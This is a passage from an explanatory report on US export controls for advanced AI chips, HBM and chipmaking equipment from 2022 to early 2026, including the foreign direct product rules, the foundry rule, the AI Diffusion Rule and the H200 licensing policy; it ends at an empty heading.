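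The procedure lets the US government see these sales in advance and stop particular ones without processing a full licence application for each. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) later split the exception in two. NAC now covers only shipments that require a notification. A new exception, Advanced Computing Authorized, covers transactions that had never required one, such as transfers within China. The new exception is also available for shipments to most of the other countries that the 2023 rule had added.

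### More countries and the buyer's parent company

The 2022 rule applied to chips going to China, so a Chinese company could order them through a dealer elsewhere or install them in its own data centre in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited credible public reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad.

The 2023 rule therefore required a licence for about forty more countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Vietnam and Kazakhstan. BIS took them from three country groups: D:1 for national security concerns, D:4 for missile technology and D:5 for arms embargoes. It left out any country that also belonged to group A:5 or A:6, which contain US allies and partners. BIS reviewed applications under a presumption of approval, except for the D:5 countries and Macau. This meant that most buyers in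 countries such as Saudi Arabia and Vietnam could still expect to get their chips, but BIS would know who the buyers were.

Buyers with a Chinese parent company do not benefit from that presumption. If a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, exporters need a licence to sell it these chips anywhere in the world, and BIS presumes denial. For example, an exporter in California can send H100s to a Canadian-owned research laboratory in Toronto without a licence, but needs one to send them to a Toronto laboratory owned by a Shenzhen company if it has knowledge of the parent.

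This ultimate-parent test is harder to apply than a country chart. The 2023 rule set no ownership percentage for an ultimate parent, and a company with investors in several countries may not have an obvious headquarters. BIS asked for comments on the definition and on whether exporters could get the information they needed. A buyer could also move its headquarters to Singapore, but it would have to convince the seller and BIS that the move was real.

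The test covers who receives a chip but not who uses it. In 2023, BIS asked cloud companies how they might identify customers who were training powerful models, and in November 2026 it addressed the problem again by interpreting the words "for an entity". BIS was more lenient with assembly and testing plants. A temporary general licence let plants in the newly covered countries keep handling controlled chips until the end of 2025, provided that neither the plants nor the final customers had a parent in a D:5 country.

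### Section 744.23: supercomputers and chip factories

China can also get computing power by combining less powerful chips or making its own. Section 744.23 of the EAR, an end-use control that the Bureau of Industry and Security created in October 2022, addresses both. The current text, *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, applies when the exporter has knowledge of the destination, use or type of user that it describes. The section also contains the ultimate-parent test for chips sold outside the listed countries.

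Under the EAR, a supercomputer is a system that can perform at least 100 quadrillion double-precision (64-bit) or 200 quadrillion single-precision (32-bit) operations per second and fits within 41,600 cubic feet, about the volume of a room 20 metres square with a three-metre ceiling. Exporters need a licence to supply many ordinary chips and computers for such a machine in China and, since 2023, in Macau or any D:5 country.

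The definition of a supercomputer comes from scientific computing, which needs high-precision numbers, but a large AI cluster can also meet it. An H100 performs up to 67 trillion double-precision operations per second, so about 1,500 of them are enough. In 2023 BIS asked whether commercial data centres were increasingly falling within the definition and how to exclude those that were purely commercial.

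For chip factories, the 2022 rule required a licence for any item subject to the EAR if the exporter knew it was for developing or producing chips at a facility in China that made any of the following:

- logic chips, which do the calculating, with non-planar transistors or at the 16/14-nanometre generation or below;
- NAND memory, used for storage, with 128 or more layers;
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, with a half-pitch (a measure of how closely the circuits sit) of 18 nanometres or less.

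BIS has since rewritten the DRAM test. "Any item" includes EAR99 goods, so a factory that makes one of these products may need a US licence to receive ordinary pipes or filters for its production line. An exporter that does not know what the factory makes needs a licence only for chip-related equipment, materials, software and technology on the control list. A separate provision covers items for making chip-production equipment in China.

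The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumes denial for these applications and offers no licence exceptions. In 2022 it made one allowance, which was to consider applications case by case for advanced factories in China owned by companies headquartered in the United States or a partner country. South Korean and Taiwanese companies had large factories in China that made chips for the world market, and a presumption of denial could have cut off supplies to those factories. BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) revised the equipment controls on the same day as the new chip thresholds.

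### What US persons may do for Chinese factories

Since 12 October 2022, a "US person" has needed a licence for much of the work of installing Japanese or Dutch equipment in Chinese factories, even when that equipment is not subject to the EAR. The term covers US citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, US companies, and anyone in the United States.

Without a licence, a US person may not ship an item to an advanced chip factory in China, service it there, or help someone else ship it, even if the item contains nothing American. The same applies to chip-related items for a factory whose capabilities the person does not know, and to certain chip-making tools regardless of their use. In 2023 BIS extended these restrictions to Macau and the D:5 countries.

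The legal basis for restricting US persons is less direct than for the other controls. The Export Control Reform Act lets BIS regulate what US persons do to support weapons of mass destruction, missiles and foreign military intelligence, but it does not mention commercial chip factories. BIS argued that advanced chips "could" contribute to such weapons and that China's policy of military-civil fusion, which joins civilian research to the defence industry, made it hard to tell which ones would. The licence requirement therefore applies even to a factory that makes only phone processors. A US person who believes there is no link to weapons has to argue this in a licence application, which BIS reviews under a presumption of denial.

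After companies asked which everyday work the rule covered, BIS wrote its answers into the EAR in 2023. The restriction covers people who authorise shipments, carry out deliveries or service the equipment. It does not cover public information, the results of fundamental research, or clerical staff who carry out others' decisions. US persons may also work under their employer's BIS licence. People who work for companies headquartered in the United States or a partner country such as Canada are now generally exempt, unless a company from Macau or a D:5 country owns most of their employer.

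Some commenters said the rule discriminated against Americans abroad and that Chinese factories could replace them with engineers of other nationalities. BIS replied that being a US person brings responsibilities as well as benefits. Another commenter warned that some Americans might give up their nationality to help China build advanced chips, and that the Chinese government would compensate them for obtaining a third country's passport. BIS could only discourage this, since it has no authority over immigration. BIS expected only five licence applications a year under the original rule, so it probably thought most people would stop the work rather than ask permission. The rule probably did the most harm to Chinese factories where American engineers had knowledge that was hard to replace, and its effect should weaken as the factories train their own staff.

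### What performance thresholds measure and what they miss

A performance threshold is easier to apply than a rule based on military use, because an exporter can work out a chip's TPP from a data sheet without knowing anything about the customer, and a customs officer can check the result. TPP also matters for AI training because the total arithmetic needed to train a model sets a minimum for the number of chips and the time required. A country with less computing power therefore has to train smaller models or wait longer. Multiplying by the bit length lets officials compare chips that use different number formats.

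The main weakness of the rules is that designers know the limits in advance. Nvidia sold products just outside the 2022 rule within weeks, and did so again after the 2023 rule. The 2023 thresholds were still much more effective at limiting arithmetic performance, so these redesigns do not prove that the controls failed. The H800, designed for the 2022 rule, had the full total processing performance (TPP) of an H100, while the H20, designed for the 2023 rule, has only 15 per cent of it.

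The rules do not limit memory, which matters more than arithmetic speed for some work. When a model writes text, it produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored in one byte each, fills 70 gigabytes. The H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes per second, so it can produce at most about 48 tokens per second for a single user. The H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes per second and can reach about 57. With many users at once, the chip does more arithmetic for every byte it reads, and the H100 is faster.

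The H20 is therefore poor for training a large model from scratch but good for running one. That distinction became more important as developers began to improve models by having them write out long chains of reasoning, which uses a lot of memory bandwidth. BIS responded by adding high-bandwidth memory to 3A090 in December 2024, and in April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 itself needed a licence.

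Clusters are harder to control with a limit on individual chips. About seven H20s have the TPP of one H100, and their fast links make them easier to combine. The main US answer is the supercomputer rule, which counts the whole system. An H20 performs 44 trillion single-precision operations per second, so a machine with about 4,500 of them would meet the rule's definition of a supercomputer, even though none of the chips falls under 3A090. However, the rule applies only if the exporter knows about the machine, and a buyer can order in small lots or spread the chips over a larger space to avoid it.

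In 2023 BIS also asked industry for a technical solution. One idea was to let a group of up to 256 AI chips communicate at full speed with each other but limit traffic in or out of the group to one gigabyte per second. Each chip would use cryptographic keys to identify the others in its group. Buyers could use such a product to run models or train small ones, but they could not combine thousands of the groups to train a large one, so BIS might exempt it from 3A090. This would bring the speed of the data link back into the rules, but the limit would have to be much lower than in 2022 and hard for the buyer to remove.

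## US control of foreign-made chips and equipment, 2020 to January 2025

Factories in Taiwan make most of the AI chips that the 2022 and 2023 rules control, and Dutch and Japanese companies make much of the equipment in chip factories. A law that covered only shipments from the United States would miss most of this trade, so the EAR also cover some goods that one foreign company makes abroad and sells to another. The de minimis rule covers foreign products based on the controlled US content in them, and the foreign direct product rule covers foreign products based on the US technology, software or equipment used to make them.

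A product that meets either rule is "subject to the EAR", but the seller needs a licence only if the usual checks on the product, destination, buyer and use require one.

### The de minimis rule

Under Part 734 of the EAR, which defines the regulations' reach, a foreign-made product normally stays outside the EAR if controlled US content makes up no more than 25 per cent of its value. The limit is 10 per cent for countries under the tightest US restrictions, such as Cuba and North Korea.

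Under BIS's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 734—Guidelines for De Minimis Rules* (2025), the manufacturer works out the ECCN of each US part. A part counts as controlled content only if it would need a licence to go to the same destination by itself.

Suppose a German company sells a laboratory instrument for $2 million. It contains $420,000 of US electronics that need a licence for export to China and $150,000 of US cables and power supplies that do not.

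- For a buyer in China, the controlled share is 420,000 ÷ 2,000,000, or 21 per cent. The instrument is below the 25 per cent limit and outside the EAR.
- For a buyer in Cuba, the cables and power supplies count too, because the US embargo covers almost everything. The share is 570,000 ÷ 2,000,000, or 28.5 per cent, well above the 10 per cent limit.

For some products the limit is zero, so any controlled US content brings them under the EAR. The zero limit applies, for example, to a type of lithography machine used for advanced logic chips, unless the country that first exports the machine also controls it. Japan added such machines to its own control list in July 2023, and the Netherlands did so in September 2024.

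Manufacturers can avoid a percentage rule by replacing American parts. The rule also works poorly for chips, because a processor made in Taiwan may contain no American parts even if an American company designed it and the foundry used American machines.

### The foreign direct product rule and Huawei

The foreign direct product rule has several versions, and each combines a test of how the product was made with a test of where it is going or who will receive it. A product meets the first test if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a factory whose essential equipment is itself the direct product of such technology or software. Essential equipment includes testing machines. A single US-designed etching machine on a Taiwanese production line can therefore be enough to bring the line's chips within the rule.

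The foreign direct product rule existed for decades before BIS used it against a single company. In May 2020 BIS applied it to chips that Huawei designed and foreign foundries made with US equipment. Huawei could still buy chips that other companies designed, so BIS widened the rule in August. According to guidance from BIS (2022), the wider version took effect on 17 August 2020. It covers foreign-made items that will go into anything Huawei produces, buys or orders, and any transaction in which Huawei takes part. BIS marks the companies subject to this version with "Footnote 1" on the Entity List.

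TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that made Huawei's best phone processors, stopped supplying the company in September 2020. Huawei did not release a phone with a comparable Chinese-made processor until 2023. TSMC's sales to Huawei had broken no Taiwanese law, but it complied with the US controls because it could not run its factories without American equipment.

BIS soon reused the method. The Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule* describes how the 2022 "Footnote 4" version of the rule extended the Huawei approach to Chinese organisations that US officials linked to advanced computing and weapons of mass destruction. Two other versions that year covered Russia and Belarus. The October 2022 chip rule added one for AI chips and another for supercomputers. Because of the AI chip version, an H100 made in Taiwan is subject to the EAR even if it never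 enters the United States. The Japanese company TIMEWELL (2026) counted eleven versions in the EAR by October 2026.

### The equipment rules of December 2024

On 2 December 2024 BIS extended the same approach to chipmaking machines by adding two new versions of the product rule. BIS explained in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) that Chinese companies were still buying foreign-made machines that depended on US technology. American-made versions already needed a licence for advanced factories in China.

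The equipment rule applies to a list of the more advanced machines, including certain etching, deposition and lithography tools, and covers any buyer in Macau or Country Group D:5, which includes China. The "Footnote 5" rule covers most other chip-making equipment on the US control list, but only if a company marked with Footnote 5 on the Entity List buys it, orders it or otherwise takes part in the sale. BIS gave the mark to companies it believed were making advanced chips or could do so. Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024) counts nine new and seven existing entries with the mark.

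BIS has since widened the Footnote 5 rule. The version in force in August 2026 also covers sales to any factory that makes advanced logic or DRAM chips in Macau or a D:5 country, even if the factory's owner is not on the Entity List.

Both rules can apply to a machine because it contains a single chip from a production line with US-designed equipment, even if the chip is not American. Production includes assembly, testing and packaging as well as work on the wafer. BIS said its supply-chain data showed that such equipment was so common in chip factories that sellers should presume it had been used to produce any chip. It added this presumption to its compliance guidance as "Red Flag 26", which a seller must resolve before shipping.

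Almost every modern chip-making machine contains a chip, so the BIS red flag applies to almost all of them. A legal commentary on Mondaq called the warning "practically a red blanket" and asked whether BIS could name a machine without a chip. The presumption behind the red flag concerns the equipment used to make the chip, so even a machine with only Taiwanese and Korean chips raises it. The commentary wrongly describes the presumption as one of US origin.

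BIS also changed the de minimis rule to match, setting the limit at zero for machines that are covered by either product rule and contain a US-origin chip on the control list, however little the chip is worth.

### Which countries BIS exempted

Canada was among 33 countries whose exporters BIS exempted from the licence requirement under the equipment rule. The list also includes Japan, the Netherlands, Germany and the United Kingdom, but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel. BIS said the exempted governments belonged to multilateral export control regimes and had their own legal power to control the important machines. Exporters in other countries can also qualify for an exemption if their government adopts equivalent controls. An exporter with a parent company in Macau or a D:5 country cannot use either exemption.

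The same list largely determines who needs a licence under the Footnote 5 rule. South Korean exporters need one only for machines in ECCN 3B993, one of the new entries, and only if South Korea does not control those machines in an equivalent way. Companies from exempted countries also need a licence for 3B993 machines they ship from plants in places such as Malaysia.

The exemption therefore rewarded governments that had their own controls or could adopt them. It also left the largest foreign toolmakers, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan, mainly under their own governments' rules. A later section compares those rules with Canada's.

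### A machine built in Malaysia

Suppose a Malaysian company builds an advanced plasma etching machine in Penang, and a chip factory in Wuhan orders it in January 2025. The machine has no American parts, but a processor on its control board came from a foundry in Taiwan.

1. The company classifies the machine. Its specifications match ECCN 3B001.c, which is on the equipment rule's list.
2. It checks the US content and finds none, so the de minimis rule does not apply. A single listed US-origin chip would have changed this result.
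3. It checks how the processor was made. Under Red Flag 26 it has to presume that the Taiwanese foundry used US-designed equipment, unless it can show otherwise. It cannot, so it treats the machine as subject to the EAR.
4. It checks the destination. China is in Group D:5, so the machine needs a licence unless an exemption applies.
5. Malaysia is not on the exemption list and has no equivalent controls, so the company must apply to BIS.
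6. If the Wuhan factory makes advanced chips, the end-use control in section 744.23 also applies, and BIS presumes denial.

The result depends on the exporter, the machine and the buyer. Every machine in the next table contains a chip made with US-designed equipment but has no US-origin parts.

| Machine | Exporter | Buyer in China | Licence under the two product rules, as issued in December 2024 |
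|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced etcher (3B001.c) | Malaysian company, from Malaysia | Any chip factory | Required |
| Advanced etcher (3B001.c) | Canadian company, from Canada | Chip factory not on the Entity List | Not required |
| Advanced etcher (3B001.c) | Chinese-owned company, from Canada | Any chip factory | Required |
| Simpler machine (3B991) | Malaysian company, from Malaysia | Factory making older chips, not on the Entity List | Not required |
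| Simpler machine (3B991) | Malaysian company, from Malaysia | Footnote 5 company | Required |
| Simpler machine (3B991) | Canadian company, from Canada | Footnote 5 company | Not required |

The Canadian company's exemption covers only machines that are subject to the EAR solely because of the new product rule or the new zero limit. If controlled US parts made up 30 per cent of the etcher's value, the ordinary 25 per cent rule would cover it wherever it was built. The company may also need a Canadian permit.

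### High-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM chips placed next to the processor, with far more connections than ordinary memory. The December 2024 rule put it in a new paragraph, 3A090.c. Most HBM comes from the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung, and the AI chip version of the product rule brings their foreign-made stacks under the EAR.

The 2023 thresholds had restricted finished processors. BIS wanted the new HBM control to slow China's production of its own substitute AI chips, which relied on imported HBM.

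The threshold is a memory bandwidth density of more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. The exporter divides the stack's bandwidth by its area:

- An older HBM2 stack that moves 256 gigabytes per second and covers about 92 square millimetres has a density of about 2.8.
- An HBM3 stack that moves 819 gigabytes per second on a slightly larger area has a density of about 7.

BIS based the threshold on bandwidth density because buyers could have gotten around a limit on total bandwidth by combining more small stacks. BIS said every HBM stack then in production exceeded the threshold.

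The control applies to HBM sold separately. Once a manufacturer has packaged the memory with a processor, the processor's TPP and performance density determine the classification, so Nvidia's H20 remained outside 3A090 after this rule despite its large, fast memory.

Exporters need a licence to send HBM to Macau or a D:5 country, or to companies based there that operate elsewhere. BIS presumes denial, except when the recipient is a foreign-owned company operating in China. A licence exception covers stacks with a density below 3.3, which in practice means older ones. It lets a company send them to a packaging plant in China owned by a US or allied company, as long as the sender tracks what goes in and what comes back. The rule allows both US-headquartered companies and companies from Country Group A:5, which includes South Korea, to use this exception, although the Mondaq commentary says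 that only US-headquartered companies can.

BIS rewrote its definition of advanced DRAM at the same time. The old test measured circuit spacing, so a factory could add memory by stacking chips without crossing the limit. Under the new test, DRAM is advanced if its memory cells are smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or it holds more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre.

### The new listings and China's response

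In a companion rule, BIS added 140 organisations to the Entity List, including chip factories and toolmakers. Another summary on Mondaq says the organisations came from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. BIS accused some of supporting military production and others of helping Huawei or evading US controls. One listed factory could still receive equipment for older chips under a new licence exception. Its suppliers had to notify BIS 45 days before each shipment, report each installation and confirm every year that the factory was not using the equipment for advanced chips.

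BIS also told suppliers to look for signs that a listed company was continuing its work under another name. One red flag is a new customer whose senior engineers also work for a listed company. Another is a request for a machine that the supplier originally customised for a company now on the list. If a factory for older chips is physically connected to one for advanced chips, suppliers have to treat the two buildings as a single advanced factory unless they can show otherwise.

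The rule also affected software that Chinese companies had already bought. BIS clarified that sending a customer a new licence key counts as an export of the software it unlocks. A chip designer with an annual subscription could therefore lose access at renewal, even if the original sale was legal.

China retaliated within a day by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States and restricting exports of graphite (Holland & Knight, 2024). Gallium and germanium are important for some chips. China suspended the ban in November 2025.

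### The foundry rule of January 2025

Even complete product rules did not help if a foundry did not know what it was making. A foundry manufactures from a customer's design and often relies on the customer to say how fast the finished chip will be. In October 2024, reports emerged that a Huawei AI processor contained silicon made by TSMC. Sophgo, a Chinese design company, had reportedly ordered it.

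A Bureau of Industry and Security rule took effect on 16 January 2025, with compliance due by the end of the month. In it, the bureau described how hard it was for foundries to tell which chips reached the 3A090 threshold. Since 2023 it had told them to be suspicious of chips that had HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, but some chips with fewer transistors could also reach the threshold. A customer could order a die just under the transistor limit and have another company package it into a faster product. Contracts sometimes barred foundries from examining the design, and foundries that had the design still found it hard to estimate performance.

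BIS replaced this warning with a presumption. It applies to logic chips that use non-planar transistors or belong to the 16/14-nanometre generation or below. If a foundry or an assembly and testing company wants to export such a chip, BIS presumes that the chip belongs in 3A090.a and is for data centres. The presumption about data centres prevents the company from relying on the exclusion for gaming chips. A chip for a phone or a car therefore starts out classified as a controlled AI chip.

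The exporter can overcome the presumption in three ways:

- An approved or authorised company designed the chip. BIS published a list of approved designers, including Nvidia and Apple, and a committee of officials decides whether to add others. As issued, the rule also authorised most designers headquartered in Taiwan or certain partner countries until April 2026, after which they had to have applied for approval. The designer's own classification of the chip then applies, so Nvidia still has to declare an H100 as 3A090.a.
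- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and confirms that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- An approved assembly and testing company packages the chip and confirms the same thing.

For chips without HBM, the rule raises the transistor limit to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. Most phone processors have around 20 billion transistors, well below these limits, while the H100 has 80 billion.

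BIS chose measures that manufacturers can check. A foundry knows which process it used, and it can work out the transistor count with the packaging company. But transistor count is a rough guide to AI performance because it includes memory and other circuits as well as arithmetic units, so a harmless chip can exceed the limit. A small Chinese designer of car chips would probably have to switch to an approved packaging company, while a large American designer could carry on as before.

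BIS also added 16 organisations, including Sophgo, to the Entity List that week. Fourteen were in China and two in Singapore. The foundry rule appeared within days of the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader licensing system. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the two rules as working together to close off China's access to advanced computing. The next administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, but the EAR still contained the foundry rule's presumption in August 2026.

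### Objections to US reach

International law generally lets a state regulate what happens on its territory and what its own nationals do. A Malaysian company's sale of a Malaysian machine to a Chinese factory is neither. The United States claims authority over such sales based on the US origin of the technology involved. The European Community disputed a similar claim in 1982, when it protested that US controls on equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline violated international law because they applied to European companies that used American technology under licence. President Ronald Reagan lifted the controls that November.

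US courts have had little opportunity to settle the question, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS rules from the usual judicial review of agency decisions. Foreign companies also rarely test the rules, because they could lose access to American suppliers, which would probably cost them far more than forgoing a sale to China.

The practical objection is cost. Under the December 2024 rule, a foreign toolmaker may have to trace how every chip in its machines was made. The Mondaq commentary predicted that both the HBM controls and the extra checks on the foreign equipment they buy would hurt South Korean memory companies. South Korea is a US ally, but it was not on the exemption list.

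The rules also set a precedent. In October 2025 China announced that foreign-made products would need a Chinese export licence if certain Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. It suspended the measure for a year the following month. The measure closely resembled the US de minimis rule, which made it harder for Washington to object to such controls on principle.

The US government argues that controls limited to American soil would only move production abroad. US toolmakers already had large factories in Singapore and Malaysia, and could have supplied China from there without the foreign direct product rule. In December 2024, BIS argued that machines that depend on US technology should face the same restriction wherever they are built. It also agreed to consider license applications to supply Footnote 5 companies case by case when a foreign-made machine outside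 the rule does the same job, because refusing a license would achieve little.

This reply is convincing for American companies with overseas plants but weaker for their foreign competitors, who can remove US technology from their products. Replacing US parts is relatively easy, which is why the de minimis rule alone was not enough. Avoiding chips made with US-designed tools is much harder because, BIS found, those tools are so widespread in the world's chip factories. China has the strongest reason to build production lines without them, and each extension of the US rules strengthens that reason.

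## US licensing policy from the AI Diffusion Rule to the H200 rule, 2025 to early 2026

In January 2025, during its last week in office, the Biden administration extended licensing requirements for advanced AI chips to the whole world. In January 2026, the Trump administration offered to license exports to China of chips with the same processing performance as Nvidia's H100, which the United States had withheld from China since 2022. Between those decisions, the US government abandoned the worldwide system, blocked and then allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 to China, and began asking for a share of the proceeds.

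### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS released the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion on 13 January 2025. The 2023 rule had required licences for China, about forty other countries and Chinese-owned buyers anywhere. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* explains that the new rule made the requirement worldwide. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), BIS wanted to stop China from obtaining computing power through third countries and to build up a secure network of AI data centres.

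The rule divided the world into three groups:

| Group | Members | Treatment of advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 partners, including Canada, Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom | No individual licence for companies headquartered within the group |
| Second | Most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and Singapore | Licence with a presumption of approval, up to a limit |
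| Third | Macau and Country Group D:5 | Licence with a presumption of denial |

BIS set the limits in Total Processing Performance (TPP), added up over all the chips a country received. Each country in the second group could import up to 790 million TPP through 2027 under ordinary licences, or about 50,000 H100s at 15,832 TPP each. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer per year, did not count toward the limit.

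Larger projects had to go through a programme for approved data-centre operators, called validated end users. An operator from the first group could get a single approval to build in most of the world if it kept at least 75 per cent of its controlled computing power within that group and put no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside it. Each operator from the second group had a separate limit in each country.

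The rule also controlled model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it. BIS required a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, unless the developer had published them. Ten thousand H100s would need about four months to do that many operations at their full 16-bit speed, and much longer in practice, because chips rarely run at full speed.

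Canada was in the most favoured group. A Canadian company in Toronto could still buy H100s without applying to BIS, but the sale now relied on a licence exception with conditions. A Toronto subsidiary of an Indian company could not use that exception because its parent was in the second group. Canadian cloud companies could apply to become validated end users and build data centres abroad.

### The decision not to enforce it

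BIS gave exporters 120 days to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule and a year to meet some of the security requirements for data centres. The law firm Gibson Dunn advised companies to start preparing because it expected the concerns behind the rule to influence Trump officials too (*BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access*, 2025).

On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the AI Diffusion Rule's requirements were due to take effect, BIS told its enforcement staff not to enforce them. It said the rule burdened US companies and treated dozens of friendly countries as second-tier partners. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* notes that BIS promised a formal rescission (covered in a later section) and a replacement rule. Until then, exporters went back to the 2023 country groups and the ultimate-parent test.

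BIS issued three pieces of guidance the same day:

- The first concerned Huawei's Ascend AI chips. BIS believed that Huawei had developed them in violation of US export controls, so a company that used them could also be breaking US law. BIS at first said this applied to use "anywhere in the world", then softened its announcement to a warning about the risk.
- The second warned that supplying chips, or access to them, to train AI models for Chinese parties could require a licence if the supplier knew that the models were for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.
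- The third listed warning signs that a buyer might divert chips, such as a data centre that could not show it had enough power to run them.

This guidance did not limit how many chips a country could buy, and it left Chinese companies largely free to rent computing power abroad, which the Diffusion Rule had tried to restrict. In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan moved further from that rule's approach by promoting exports of American chips, models and software to allied countries.

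### The H20 and the 15 per cent share

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that the H20, which fell just outside the 2023 thresholds, now needed a licence for export to China because of its memory and data-link speeds. BIS could do this without changing the control list. Nvidia disclosed a $5.5 billion charge linked to the requirement, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026).

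Three months later, the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume H20 sales to China (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In a letter, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) asked the Commerce Department how it would keep the chips from the Chinese military and how much they could improve the military's AI if diverted.

In August, BIS approved sales of the H20 and AMD's similar MI308 on the condition that the US government receive 15 per cent of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service identified two possible legal obstacles. The Constitution forbids federal taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids BIS from charging fees for considering or issuing licences. The companies' agreement to pay may weaken the comparison with a tax, although an exporter that must pay to get a licence has little choice.

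Beijing then raised security concerns about the H20 and told Chinese companies to stop buying it. Nvidia halted production with about 700,000 promised chips undelivered, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*. In September 2025 China's market regulator also accused Nvidia of violating the terms of a 2020 antitrust review.

### The H200 rule

On 8 December 2025 President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the government would receive 25 per cent of the sales. The H200 has nearly seven times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20. It has the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips stayed off limits.

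The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into the EAR on 15 January 2026. Exporters still need a licence for every H200 they send to China. The rule changed the review standard from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for chips that have both:

- a TPP below 21,000; and
- a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

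The second limit covers all the DRAM attached to the chip, whether or not it is in the same package. The 2023 thresholds had no such limit.

The next table tests four chips, using the manufacturers' specifications.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Below both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
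| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | about 8,000 | No, exceeds both |

AMD's MI325X falls less than 1 per cent below the limit on total processing performance (TPP), so BIS probably set the limit to fit that chip. Nvidia would have to cut the B200's TPP by more than 40 per cent to qualify.

Meeting the performance limits is only the start. The applicant must also satisfy conditions on supply, customers and testing:

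1. **US supply.** The applicant certifies that the sale will not delay any order from a US customer or divert foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for US users.
2. **Volume.** The total processing performance of the model shipped to China and Macau may not exceed 50 per cent of the total shipped for use in the United States since the model first went on sale.
3. **Military use and listed parties.** The chips may not be for military, military-intelligence or weapons uses. Nobody on the Entity List may take part in the sale or use the chips remotely.
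4. **Customer checks.** The applicant describes how the buyer will screen its own customers and secure the site. It also lists the intended remote users from China and seven other countries, including Russia and Iran.
5. **Cloud services.** A buyer that rents out the chips may not pass on model weights trained on them to users that the application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees.
6. **Testing.** An independent laboratory in the United States checks a sample from each shipment before it leaves. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the sale.

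If a company had shipped one million H200s to US customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China. A chip designed only for China would have no allowance, because it would have no US shipments. This removes the incentive to make another chip like the H20 under the new policy, although companies can still sell chips below the licensing thresholds.

The volume limit is easy to calculate, but the supply condition is much harder to verify because Nvidia uses the same foundry, TSMC, for its older and newer chips. Officials would have to judge what TSMC would have made without the Chinese orders. The customer checks depend largely on information from the buyer, and the Congressional Research Service notes that BIS has had difficulty inspecting licensed users in China.

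### The tariff and the route through the United States

The 25 per cent payment comes from a tariff that is separate from the BIS rule. Trump imposed the tariff by proclamation on 14 January 2026, under a law that allows import restrictions for national security. It applies to a narrow range of advanced chips, including H200s bound for China, but exempts chips for US data centres and several other domestic uses.

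TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan. Nvidia has to bring each chip into the United States for inspection before exporting it to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. The US government collects the 25 per cent when the chip enters. The payment is legally an import duty, though Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* calls it a cut of revenue.

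The distinction between an import duty and an export tax may help the government in court, because the Constitution allows import duties but forbids export taxes. A challenger could argue that a duty on chips imported only to be re-exported is an export tax in practice. Nvidia has little reason to bring that case while it needs licences from the same government.

The route also helps explain why the new policy covers only exports from the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security kept the presumption of denial for re-exports, exports from abroad and transfers within China. It gave no separate reason, but a chip shipped directly from Taiwan or Canada to China would bypass both the US laboratory and US customs.

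If a Toronto distributor wanted to sell 100 H200s to a buyer in Shenzhen, BIS would presume denial of the re-export licence, even though it would review an application to ship the same chips from California case by case. In principle, the distributor could return the chips to the United States, where an exporter could apply to ship them to China under all the conditions above. The Shenzhen buyer would also need a licence to transfer the chips to another company within China.

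BIS also presumes denial when a Chinese-owned company wants H200s outside China. The same company can therefore qualify for case-by-case review for a data centre in Shenzhen but not for one in Toronto. This makes more sense as a limit on Chinese companies building AI capacity abroad, where they may have access to better power supplies and more chips. Concern about distance from the Chinese military would not easily explain it alone.

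### What Washington approved

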